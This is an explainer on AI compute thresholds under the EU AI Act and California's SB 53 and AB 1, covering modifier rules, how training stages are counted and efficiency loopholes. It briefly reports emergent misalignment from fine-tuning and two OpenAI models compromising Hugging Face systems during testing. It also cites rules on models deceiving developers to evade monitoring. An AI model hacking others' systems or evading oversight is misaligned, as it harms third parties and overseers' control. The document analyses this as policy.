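Companies that don't sign the Code must show that they comply in some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information, including requests about modifications throughout a model's life.

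### When another company modifies the model

A downstream modifier is someone other than the original provider who changes the model and isn't acting on the provider's behalf. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only when the new version differs significantly from the original in its generality, capabilities, or systemic risk. It takes a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold.

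| Who modifies the model | Compute line | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Original provider | None | Keep documentation up to date; for systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing the risks |
| Another company, model without systemic risk | One third of the original compute, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if unknown | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary, covering only the modification |
| Another company, model with systemic risk | One third of the original compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if unknown | All the duties for systemic risk, including notifying the Commission |
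| Another company, below these lines | Not reached | Usually none as a model provider |

A modifier based outside the EU that becomes a provider must also appoint a representative there. If it releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence, it can avoid that duty and the documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk.

For ordinary fine-tuning, the one-third rule is really a test of how much data the modifier used. The number of parameters, N, stays the same, so by the 6ND formula

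modification compute / original compute = 6ND′ / 6ND = D′ / D

where D′ is the number of tokens in the new training and D is the number in the original run. The developers of Olmo 3 pre-trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens, so another company would have to fine-tune it on more than 1.8 trillion to reach the line. The developers' own supervised fine-tuning used about 22 billion, just over 1% of that. The Commission made the line relative because processing the same data takes more compute in a larger model, and it wanted to treat modifications alike whatever the model's size.

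A modification can use a lot of compute and still fall below the one-third threshold. One third of 10^25 FLOP is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. If a company used that much to modify a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have used less than 7% of the original compute.

If the company didn't know how much compute the original model took, the threshold would be the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the almost 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP it could otherwise use. A modifier therefore has a good reason to ask the original provider for the number, and a provider that wants others to build on its model has a reason to publish it.

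The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its compute criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero made the model far better at competition maths, but used only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If another company had done that training, it would not have become a provider under the compute criterion.

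Cursor's Composer 1.5 is a likely exception, because its post-training took more compute than its pre-training. If another company made the base model, Cursor far exceeded the one-third threshold. Cursor could still argue that a coding model is too specialised to be general-purpose. The April 2025 draft guidelines gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might fall outside the rules for this reason, but the final guidelines omit that example.

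The EU's rule also covers a case that California's law probably misses, in which one company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 7 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. In the EU, both companies are providers, because the original model already has systemic risk and the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute.

#### Gaps between companies

The final guidelines leave a small gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but the modifier's compute is only 31% of the original amount.

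According to *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by the law professor Hacker and the operations management professor Holweg, the April draft would have made the modifier a provider because the combined total crossed 10^25 FLOP. They supported that test because it would stop companies from avoiding the duties by splitting development among themselves. The final guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't repeat it. A single modification that uses less than a third of the original model's compute can lift a model over the threshold only if the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but several companies modifying a model in turn could lift a smaller one over it.

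When a model is fine-tuned through an API, it isn't obvious which company is modifying it. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and it considers control over the weights an important factor. Since OpenAI kept the weights, a customer's fine-tuned version of GPT-3 could count as OpenAI's own modification and fall within the original model's life cycle.

### Is one third of the compute the right test?

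The main advantage of the rule is certainty, because a company can often tell that it is far below the threshold by comparing two rough numbers, without running any tests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that modifiers should become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who pointed out that many European businesses don't develop their own models.

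One company that Endal and colleagues describe sells a platform of chatbots built on GPT-4, which it customises with prompts and by letting the chatbots look things up in clients' documents. The company concluded that it wasn't a model provider, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. If every such customisation made a company a provider, thousands of businesses would have to document changes that pose little risk.

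The Commission also argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk, so the modifier should be responsible for assessing that risk. This implies that the original provider can anticipate the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own assessment. If that were true, the one-third rule would leave few serious risks unexamined.

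The evidence on fine-tuning makes the one-third rule hard to accept. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Even at 1,000 tokens each, those examples would total 6 million tokens, about 300,000 times fewer than the rule would require for Olmo 3. Hacker and Holweg cite this effect as a reason not to assume that a small dataset is harmless. They also give the example of a company that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If the company isn't a provider, nobody has a duty under the Act to assess the modified model.

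*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) raises similar objections to compute-based lines. Such lines miss modifications that increase risk but use little compute, such as light fine-tuning that removes safeguards, and a developer can stop just below the line or arrange its training to use less compute. Endal and colleagues add that modifiers may struggle to estimate the original model's compute without help from its provider. The fallback lines address this estimation problem, but they don't make compute a better sign of risk.

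The one-third threshold is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the model changed significantly, so the Commission could treat a company as a provider after a much smaller modification. But the Commission's FAQ describes the exceptional cases as "specifically" those above one third, and a business reading that would reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to do anything below that threshold. Frequent exceptions would also make the rule less certain.

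#### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

Hacker and Holweg considered treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless tests showed that its risks had not changed. They thought this fitted the Act's focus on risk, but they also thought many businesses lacked the capacity to do the tests. They instead propose keeping the one-third line and adding "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong because of the modification. Either one could make the modifier a provider, so a company below the line would become one if the check found major new risks.

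The check would also cover changes that use no training compute. For example, Hacker and Holweg would normally exempt a company that connects a model to its ordinary archive, but not one that connects it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency. They would apply liability law rather than model rules if workers were injured because a maintenance chatbot relied on an outdated manual, since the fault would lie in the choice of documents and not in the model.

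One proposal would spread the work by having the original provider test the base model in general conditions and the modifier test the changed version in its intended setting. If the original provider keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can run both versions to find out which company's work caused a problem. The proposal also includes a database of models and modifications, with simpler compliance options for small firms.

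This proposal would catch the hate-speech example, since anyone who looked at the training data would see the danger. It would work less well for the effect that Betley and colleagues found, because a company can't scan for a consequence it hasn't thought of. The company also has an incentive to conclude that the risks are minor. The modified model would still need some testing, perhaps with a short standard set of questions that a small firm could run cheaply.

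### What changed in 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now demand information, evaluate models, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), whichever is higher according to the guidelines.

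Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Requests like these could reveal updates that never required a notification, but only if the AI Office knows to ask about them.

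The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment and critical infrastructure, and banned systems that create non-consensual sexual images. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to Article 51 among the regulation's effects. The law firm gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the European Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates them to July 2025 and lists no revised version.

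The 10^25 threshold may change next. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritized reviewing the threshold that year over setting new criteria for systemic risk. That order would keep compute as the main test for longer, even though new criteria could better identify models that become powerful through post-training.

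Raising the threshold would also loosen the rules for companies that modify a model without knowing how much compute the original took, because the fallback cutoff for them is a third of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, such a company could use about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model with systemic risk before reaching the cutoff. That is more than 100 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

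## How is compute counted when training has many stages?

California, Illinois and the EU all add later training to a model's compute total, but mentioning reinforcement learning in a law doesn't give developers a rule for counting it. Reinforcement learning involves generating answers, scoring them and updating the model's weights, and developers have to decide which of these steps to count. If a model is close to a threshold, that decision can determine whether anyone has to report it.

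### A model close to the American threshold

Take an invented model with 200 billion active parameters. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those add to the operations.) Its developer pre-trains it on 60 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND formula takes

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (60 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

In reinforcement learning, the model then writes 20 trillion tokens of attempted answers. Writing requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter for each token:

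2 × (200 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Training on those answers requires backward passes too, so the full formula applies:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The three figures add up to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the American threshold, but leaving out the compute used to write the answers lowers the total to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below it.

California's definition includes computing for reinforcement learning. The statute doesn't mention the attempts a model generates during that stage, but the natural reading covers them because the model learns from them. A developer that used the common shortcut of applying the 6ND formula to its training tokens would leave them out without meaning to hide anything.

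Scoring the answers also takes compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a run of 100,000 batches, with 512 prompts per batch and eight answers per prompt, which requires about 400 million passes through a reward model. In the invented example, a reward model with 7 billion parameters that read every answer once would add only 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A judge as large as the model being trained would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to bring the lower total back above the threshold.

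### What the EU's annex includes

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines is much more detailed than the American laws and defines training compute in two ways. For models without systemic risk, training compute is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative total, and providers should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The invented model's training compute is about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP under the first definition and probably 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP under the second.

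The annex doesn't mention answers generated during reinforcement learning. The closest rule is about synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model. If the data isn't public, the provider must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for data the provider discarded. The rule seems to cover attempted answers too, because a model writes them and then trains on them.

Discarded data can add a lot to the compute count. In the annex's example, a provider generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten, and has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If the samples are equally long and a model is training on its own output, generation takes 2 × 100 = 200 units of compute and training takes 6 × 10 = 60. A count based only on the training data would leave out most of the compute.

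The annex also covers models that developers make by combining the weights of other models, for instance by averaging them. The total includes the compute used to produce all of those weights, so merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model above the EU's threshold with hardly any new training. The annex is less clear about merging two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Counting the base model's compute twice would make little sense, but the annex doesn't rule it out.

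The compute used to train a base model from another company also counts towards the new model's total, although the one-third rule decides whether the company that modified the base model becomes a provider.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended a similar approach in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, then allow specific exclusions. Heim co-wrote the study, although he and Koessler had argued a year earlier for counting only pre-training. The study had to interpret a law that already required a cumulative total, but it also describes how synthetic data and self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts, have blurred the boundaries between stages. Few companies disclose how they divide compute among those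 stages, so the team relied partly on informal conversations with company employees.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The annex lets providers choose how to estimate compute and describes two methods. The hardware-based method uses records of the processors:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their maximum rated speed, and U is the average share of that speed they achieved. The annex gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 hours of processor time on A100s. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50% is an assumption, and at 40% the result would be 8.6 × 10^22, below the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

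The architecture-based method calculates the number of operations from the model's design and the number of passes it made during training. For most language models, it reduces to the 6ND formula. The formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model in the annex with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens.

The two methods should agree, but they are harder to reconcile for reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3 32B Think, reasoning training took 9% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. If its developers had assumed equal utilisation in both stages, the hardware method would also have put reasoning training at 9% of the pre-training FLOP. Updating the weights took about a third of 1% of the pre-training FLOP, and generating one token for every token trained on would raise the total to less than half of 1%. Much of the difference comes from idle time, and processors also run far below their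 rated speed when a model generates one token at a time. A provider using the hardware method therefore needs to measure utilisation separately for each stage.

To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The annex excludes this repeated work from its total, but records of what the processors did include it. The repeated work can take as much compute as an extra forward pass, or a third of the 6ND figure.

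The architecture method is less accurate for long texts because 6ND omits the attention operation. The annex accepts the formula for standard models whose parameters far outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in the input, and practically every language model passes that test. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the annex cites, set a stricter condition based on the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. For a model as wide as GPT-3, attention would add substantially to the compute at about 150,000 tokens. Reasoning models can reach such lengths on long tasks, so the formula may undercount their later training most.

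Estimates must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. The April 2025 draft simply allowed approximations, according to Orrick. For the invented model's total of 1.04 × 10^26, a 30% margin gives a range from about 7.3 × 10^25 to 1.35 × 10^26. That range is too wide to establish which side of the American threshold the model is on, even if everyone agreed on how to count generated answers.

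### How to count a teacher model

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies distillation as a way of producing synthetic data, so two of the annex's rules apply to it. Under these rules, the provider counts the compute the parent model uses to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the parent model.

If the invented 200-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens to train a student with 20 billion parameters, the possible totals are very far apart.

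| What goes into the student's total | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^23 |
| Also writing the data | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Also training the teacher | 1.07 × 10^26 |

The student would be equally capable in every case, but the compute counted would differ. Under the annex, it would be the middle figure, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. If the data were public, it would be the first figure, because the European Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data, reasoning that they may be unable to tell such data from other public data.

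A developer can also train the student to match the teacher's predictions for each token, using text that the teacher didn't write. The rule on synthetic data doesn't obviously apply to this. But the teacher still has to process the text, and the general rule on capabilities would probably cover the compute used to do so.

There are practical reasons to exclude the teacher's training. A company may not know how much compute went into someone else's model, and one large teacher can have dozens of students, some of them very small. Counting the teacher's training in full for each student would put all of them above the threshold. But excluding it leaves the main source of the student's ability out of the total.

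### Counting the whole project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. The first is to count all the computing and technical costs that a developer incurs over the whole project of making a model, including the costs of training a teacher model and of versions the developer later abandoned. They worry that developers would have a reason to move work into any activity left out of the count.

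They use DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million, but the model had learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, and the figure left out the cost of making R1. The example also shows a problem with their approach. DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model, so simply adding the two projects together would count the same pre-training twice.

Their rules and the EU's annex differ on most of the difficult items.

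| Compute used for | In the EU's cumulative total? | In Casper and colleagues' total? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written during reinforcement learning | Probably | Yes |
| Training the developer's own teacher model | No | Yes |
| Training a reward model | No | Yes |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | Not if they only taught the staff something | Yes, with some grey areas |
| Recalculating results to save memory | No | Yes |
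| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Yes | No, if it doesn't also improve capabilities |
| A free, open base model from another company | Yes | No |

Counting experiments could change the total most. For the Olmo 3 family, experiments and failed runs took 82% of all GPU-hours, so including them would multiply the total by more than five. The annex excludes exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it, but it doesn't directly address a developer that trains several versions and keeps the best. That resembles generating 100 samples and keeping ten, which suggests counting every version. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would exclude abandoned versions, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole. They concede that basic research is harder to assign to a particular model, since it may contribute to many later ones.

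Their rule is narrower than the EU's in one respect, because it leaves out resources that a developer gets free from others. It excludes them because it can be impossible to find out how much compute went into an open model, and because anyone can already use the model's capabilities. Suppose a company downloaded a base model pre-trained with 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, as in the invented example, and did all the reinforcement learning itself. Under their rule, its total would be only 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the EU would count 1.04 × 10^26 for the same model.

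Casper and colleagues suggest an exception where the same developer openly released the resource within, say, six months before the new project began. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and start counting again from zero. They treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer for the same reason. They acknowledge that a modest amount of further training can greatly change a powerful open model. They mention SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning as one way to handle this, but don't recommend a figure.

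The exemption for safety work is meant to avoid penalising it, but the same training often makes a model both safer and more useful, as RLHF did for InstructGPT. The developer would have to justify each exemption and estimate in an itemised report that auditors could check. Such a report might be more useful than a precise total, because a regulator could see which stage had grown and recalculate the total under a different rule.

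Casper and colleagues would also set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and a model that met either one would be covered. Data from human experts is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute to produce. SB 1047's cost test, by contrast, could only reduce the number of models covered.

Casper and colleagues briefly raise the larger change of regulating developers or "model families" instead of individual models. Two models that differ by a little fine-tuning usually behave alike, so putting each through the same requirements would often be redundant. Casper and colleagues leave it to others to work out how to handle the exceptions. The EU already does something like this by treating a provider's later versions as one model. A rule for whole developers would go further and avoid some of the accounting, since nobody would have to decide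 which model an experiment or a shared teacher model belonged to.

### Techniques that reduce the count

Even a complete count can understate what a model can do if its developer achieved those capabilities with fewer operations. Pistillo and Villalobos analyse four relevant techniques in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, written while Executive Order 14110 was still in force.

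The first is fine-tuning, which lowers the count only if a law ignores it or treats each stage separately. Pistillo and Villalobos thought counting all fine-tuning would be impractical. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They recommend counting it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several.

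They base the 15% on a scaling law for pre-training published in 2022. The loss in that data varied by about 1%, so they looked for the increase in compute that would lower it by 2%, enough to be confident of a real improvement:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the same calculation gives about 50%. The calculation also describes the effect of more pre-training, whereas reasoning training seems to have improved o1 enormously for less than 10% extra compute, so a 15% threshold would have left that training out.

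Their second category is model reuse. It includes distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a student learns from a trained model but can surpass it, and in reincarnation, earlier models are used to speed up the training of a new one. In all three, compute spent on an older model replaces some of the compute a new one would need. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the saving is up to about tenfold and suggest two remedies. A law could cover the student whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. It could instead set a threshold ten times lower for models made this way, which would be 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

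The first remedy would cover the hypothetical student model with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in both places because of its teacher, while the second would cover it only in the EU. The tenfold figure is rough. The cited results range from a 60% saving to a fiftyfold one, and some compare model sizes instead of training compute.

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Reported compute savings range from 20% to 76%, and Pistillo and Villalobos suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, or dividing it by five to be cautious. The EU's annex now counts the compute used to train the original model, but this makes up for little of the saving. In one experiment, the small original model took 1% of the total compute, and the expanded model needed about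 half as much as training from scratch. No accounting rule can count operations that never took place, so only a lower threshold can allow for the saving. It is hard to see why a law should lower the threshold for expansion but not for every other improvement in training efficiency.

The fourth technique is to use more compute each time the model answers, for example by generating many solutions and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that the benefit usually levels off, except in maths and coding. They would convert the extra compute into its training equivalent and add it to the model's total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as one trained with 10^26.

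They expect cost to limit this technique, since the developer pays for the extra compute with every request. But they acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult in maths and coding, where hundreds of smaller models could come into scope. The amount of extra compute also depends on how the model is used. Customers can often choose how long a reasoning model thinks, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it as many times as they like. The same weights could therefore be above the threshold for one user and below it for another, and the original developer couldn't know the highest figure when it filed its report.

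## Would counting every stage catch the strongest models?

Counting every stage of training brings a model under a reporting law only if the total passes the threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That puts them below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, although some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

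The disclosure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. He calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also says outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind Claude models.

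### Does Anthropic's figure include reinforcement learning?

If the figure covered only pre-training, later stages might still have put some of these models over the threshold, and cumulative counting would have worked as intended. The day after the disclosure, LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that Sam McCandlish had clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. McCandlish is a co-founder of Anthropic and was Kaplan's co-author in 2020.

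That is a second-hand account of a short post. If it is right, California's rule for adding the stages together would not have put these models over the threshold.

The disclosure covers only "most" Claude models. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN with a guess that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thought Opus 4.5 through 4.8 probably used less. He had previously estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

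Nesov attributes his overestimate to assuming that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers, when he now suspects it used 16-bit ones. Chips can do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast as on 16-bit ones, though less precisely. California's law counts both kinds of operation equally, so two developers could run the same chips for the same number of weeks and reach totals that differ by a factor of two or more.

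If Nesov is right about the largest models, they make Anthropic a frontier developer under California law. But the law wouldn't require a published report for a version of Opus below 10^26 operations. The public loses little in this case, since Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway. But a company with equally efficient methods and no model above 10^26 operations would have no duties under the law.

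### Two reasons a strong model can fall below the line

One reason is that the developer, or the law, leaves later training out of the count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that this once seemed harmless because pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now also use significant amounts of compute for reasoning training, reward models and synthetic data, so the remedy is to count those stages too.

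The other reason is efficiency. With better data, model designs and training methods, a developer can reach the same level of ability with fewer operations, and a complete count will then be a low one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after t years is

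C(t) = C(0) / 6^t

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. Counting compute more accurately can't fix this, so a legislator would have to lower the threshold repeatedly or measure something else.

Three invented models show the difference.

| Model | Pre-training | Later training | Only pre-training counts, line at 10^26 | Every stage counts, line at 10^26 | Every stage counts, line at 10^25 |
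|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy later training | 8 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Very efficient | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^23 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If McCandlish's clarification is correct, most of the Claude models released in 2026 resemble the second or third row. Regulators can't tell which without Anthropic's actual totals, because "under 10^26" is compatible with both.

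The two reasons overlap because post-training is one of the ways models have become more efficient. Suppose later training gave the second model in the table the same gain that o1 had on hard science questions, about ninefold. It would perform on those questions like a model pre-trained with about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, partly because it also uses more compute to answer. A cumulative count would add 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the later training.

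So a law can count all post-training and still miss nearly all of its effect. This is a bigger problem for cumulative counting than developers leaving out a stage. It also means the sixfold rate probably includes some of the benefit of post-training, since benchmarks test finished models.

Nesov suggests that one version of Opus may have learned partly from a larger Anthropic model through distillation. If so, some of its apparent efficiency comes from the larger model's training, which California doesn't count.

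Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan concluded training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how regulators measure its models, but this disclosure doesn't obviously serve that interest, because it supports extending the rules to models they don't currently cover, including Anthropic's own.

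Nesov estimates that methods developers adopted in 2026 cut the compute needed to train a model of a given strength by about a factor of three. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as he supposes, a developer using the newer methods could match it with 10^26, and any further improvement would put an equally strong model below the American reporting threshold. This trend worries backslashN because proposals for international agreements on AI often rely on monitoring the few computing clusters large enough to train dangerous models.

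### The Hugging Face incident and SB 53

In July 2026, two OpenAI models compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while OpenAI was testing the models. California's frontier law, SB 53, had been in force for half a year and requires developers to report critical safety incidents. But the state held that this incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

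"Threshold" more likely refers to the law's definition of an incident than to the 10^26 line. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a reporting duty that generally depends on harm. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about an incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

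- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a frontier model, again if it causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

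An intrusion into another company's computers that injures nobody fits none of the first three unless the damage is enormous. The fourth is more arguable because it doesn't require harm, but it does require deception of the developer and evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The state evidently didn't think the incident qualified.

The compute threshold could have been a second reason, because these provisions concern frontier models, and a model below 10^26 FLOP isn't one. Neither article shows that it was. Even if each of the two models had taken 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold, the definition of an incident would still have excluded what happened, so counting compute more completely or lowering the threshold would have made no difference here.

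SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, had the same compute threshold but defined an incident differently. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents could include a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased enough, but its case would have been much harder to make. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the earlier one.

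In August, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These requests address the gap that the incident exposed, and neither involves the compute threshold.

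### California's November review

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. The background in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) includes both attempts to create bioweapons with AI products and efforts by AI agents to defeat companies' security protocols. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Newsom asked for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and expanded incident reporting.

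The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) starts from the view that the state, and not the companies, should set the baseline safety standards. The main recommendations are that California should

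- require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment
- expand incident reporting
- make developers prepare verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and give the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- take power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

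The first of these matters most for modified models. SB 53 relies on developers' own assessments and requires them to publish a report when they release a model. Under the review's approach, an outside evaluator would already be examining the model during post-training, and could notice a large jump in ability even if the work behind it added almost nothing to the compute total. The evaluator would still need a rule for deciding which developers to visit.

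California had already created parts of the system this would need. According to Moses, two laws from September set up a class of government-approved verifiers and a register of AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

### AB 1 and the lower line

On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 to turn much of the review into law. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) names two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also a sponsor, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter that goes through the text of the bill.

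Mowshowitz describes AB 1 as a tougher version of SB 53, with evaluators embedded in companies, real enforcement, and recursive self-improvement added to the list of catastrophic risks. The bill would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that it would cover more companies and extend the rules to model development. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems first. SB 27, a more aggressive bill introduced the same day, would limit how fast developers can advance.

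A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the second model in the table above and probably many of the Claude models Kaplan described. Nesov's new guess for the Opus 4 series is roughly 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of his old one.

It would also close some of the gaps that arise when more than one company trains a model, provided that AB 1 keeps the rest of SB 53's definition. A company that retrained another company's model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would become a frontier developer based on its own training alone. Two companies that split the training of a model would both become frontier developers if each used more than 10^25 FLOP. Light fine-tuning would still fall far below the threshold.

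The improvement may not last long. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months. California's bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, as Moses notes, and an earlier start generally needs a two-thirds vote or another special route. If AB 1 passes in 2027 and takes effect in January 2028, a developer could then use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that needs about 7 × 10^25 today. Measured by model ability, the new threshold would start out only slightly stricter than the old one is today.

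That calculation assumes that the sixfold rate holds and applies to the abilities that matter for safety, and either assumption could be wrong. Still, it suggests that legislators who choose 10^25 should also decide who can change the threshold and how quickly. Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the threshold.

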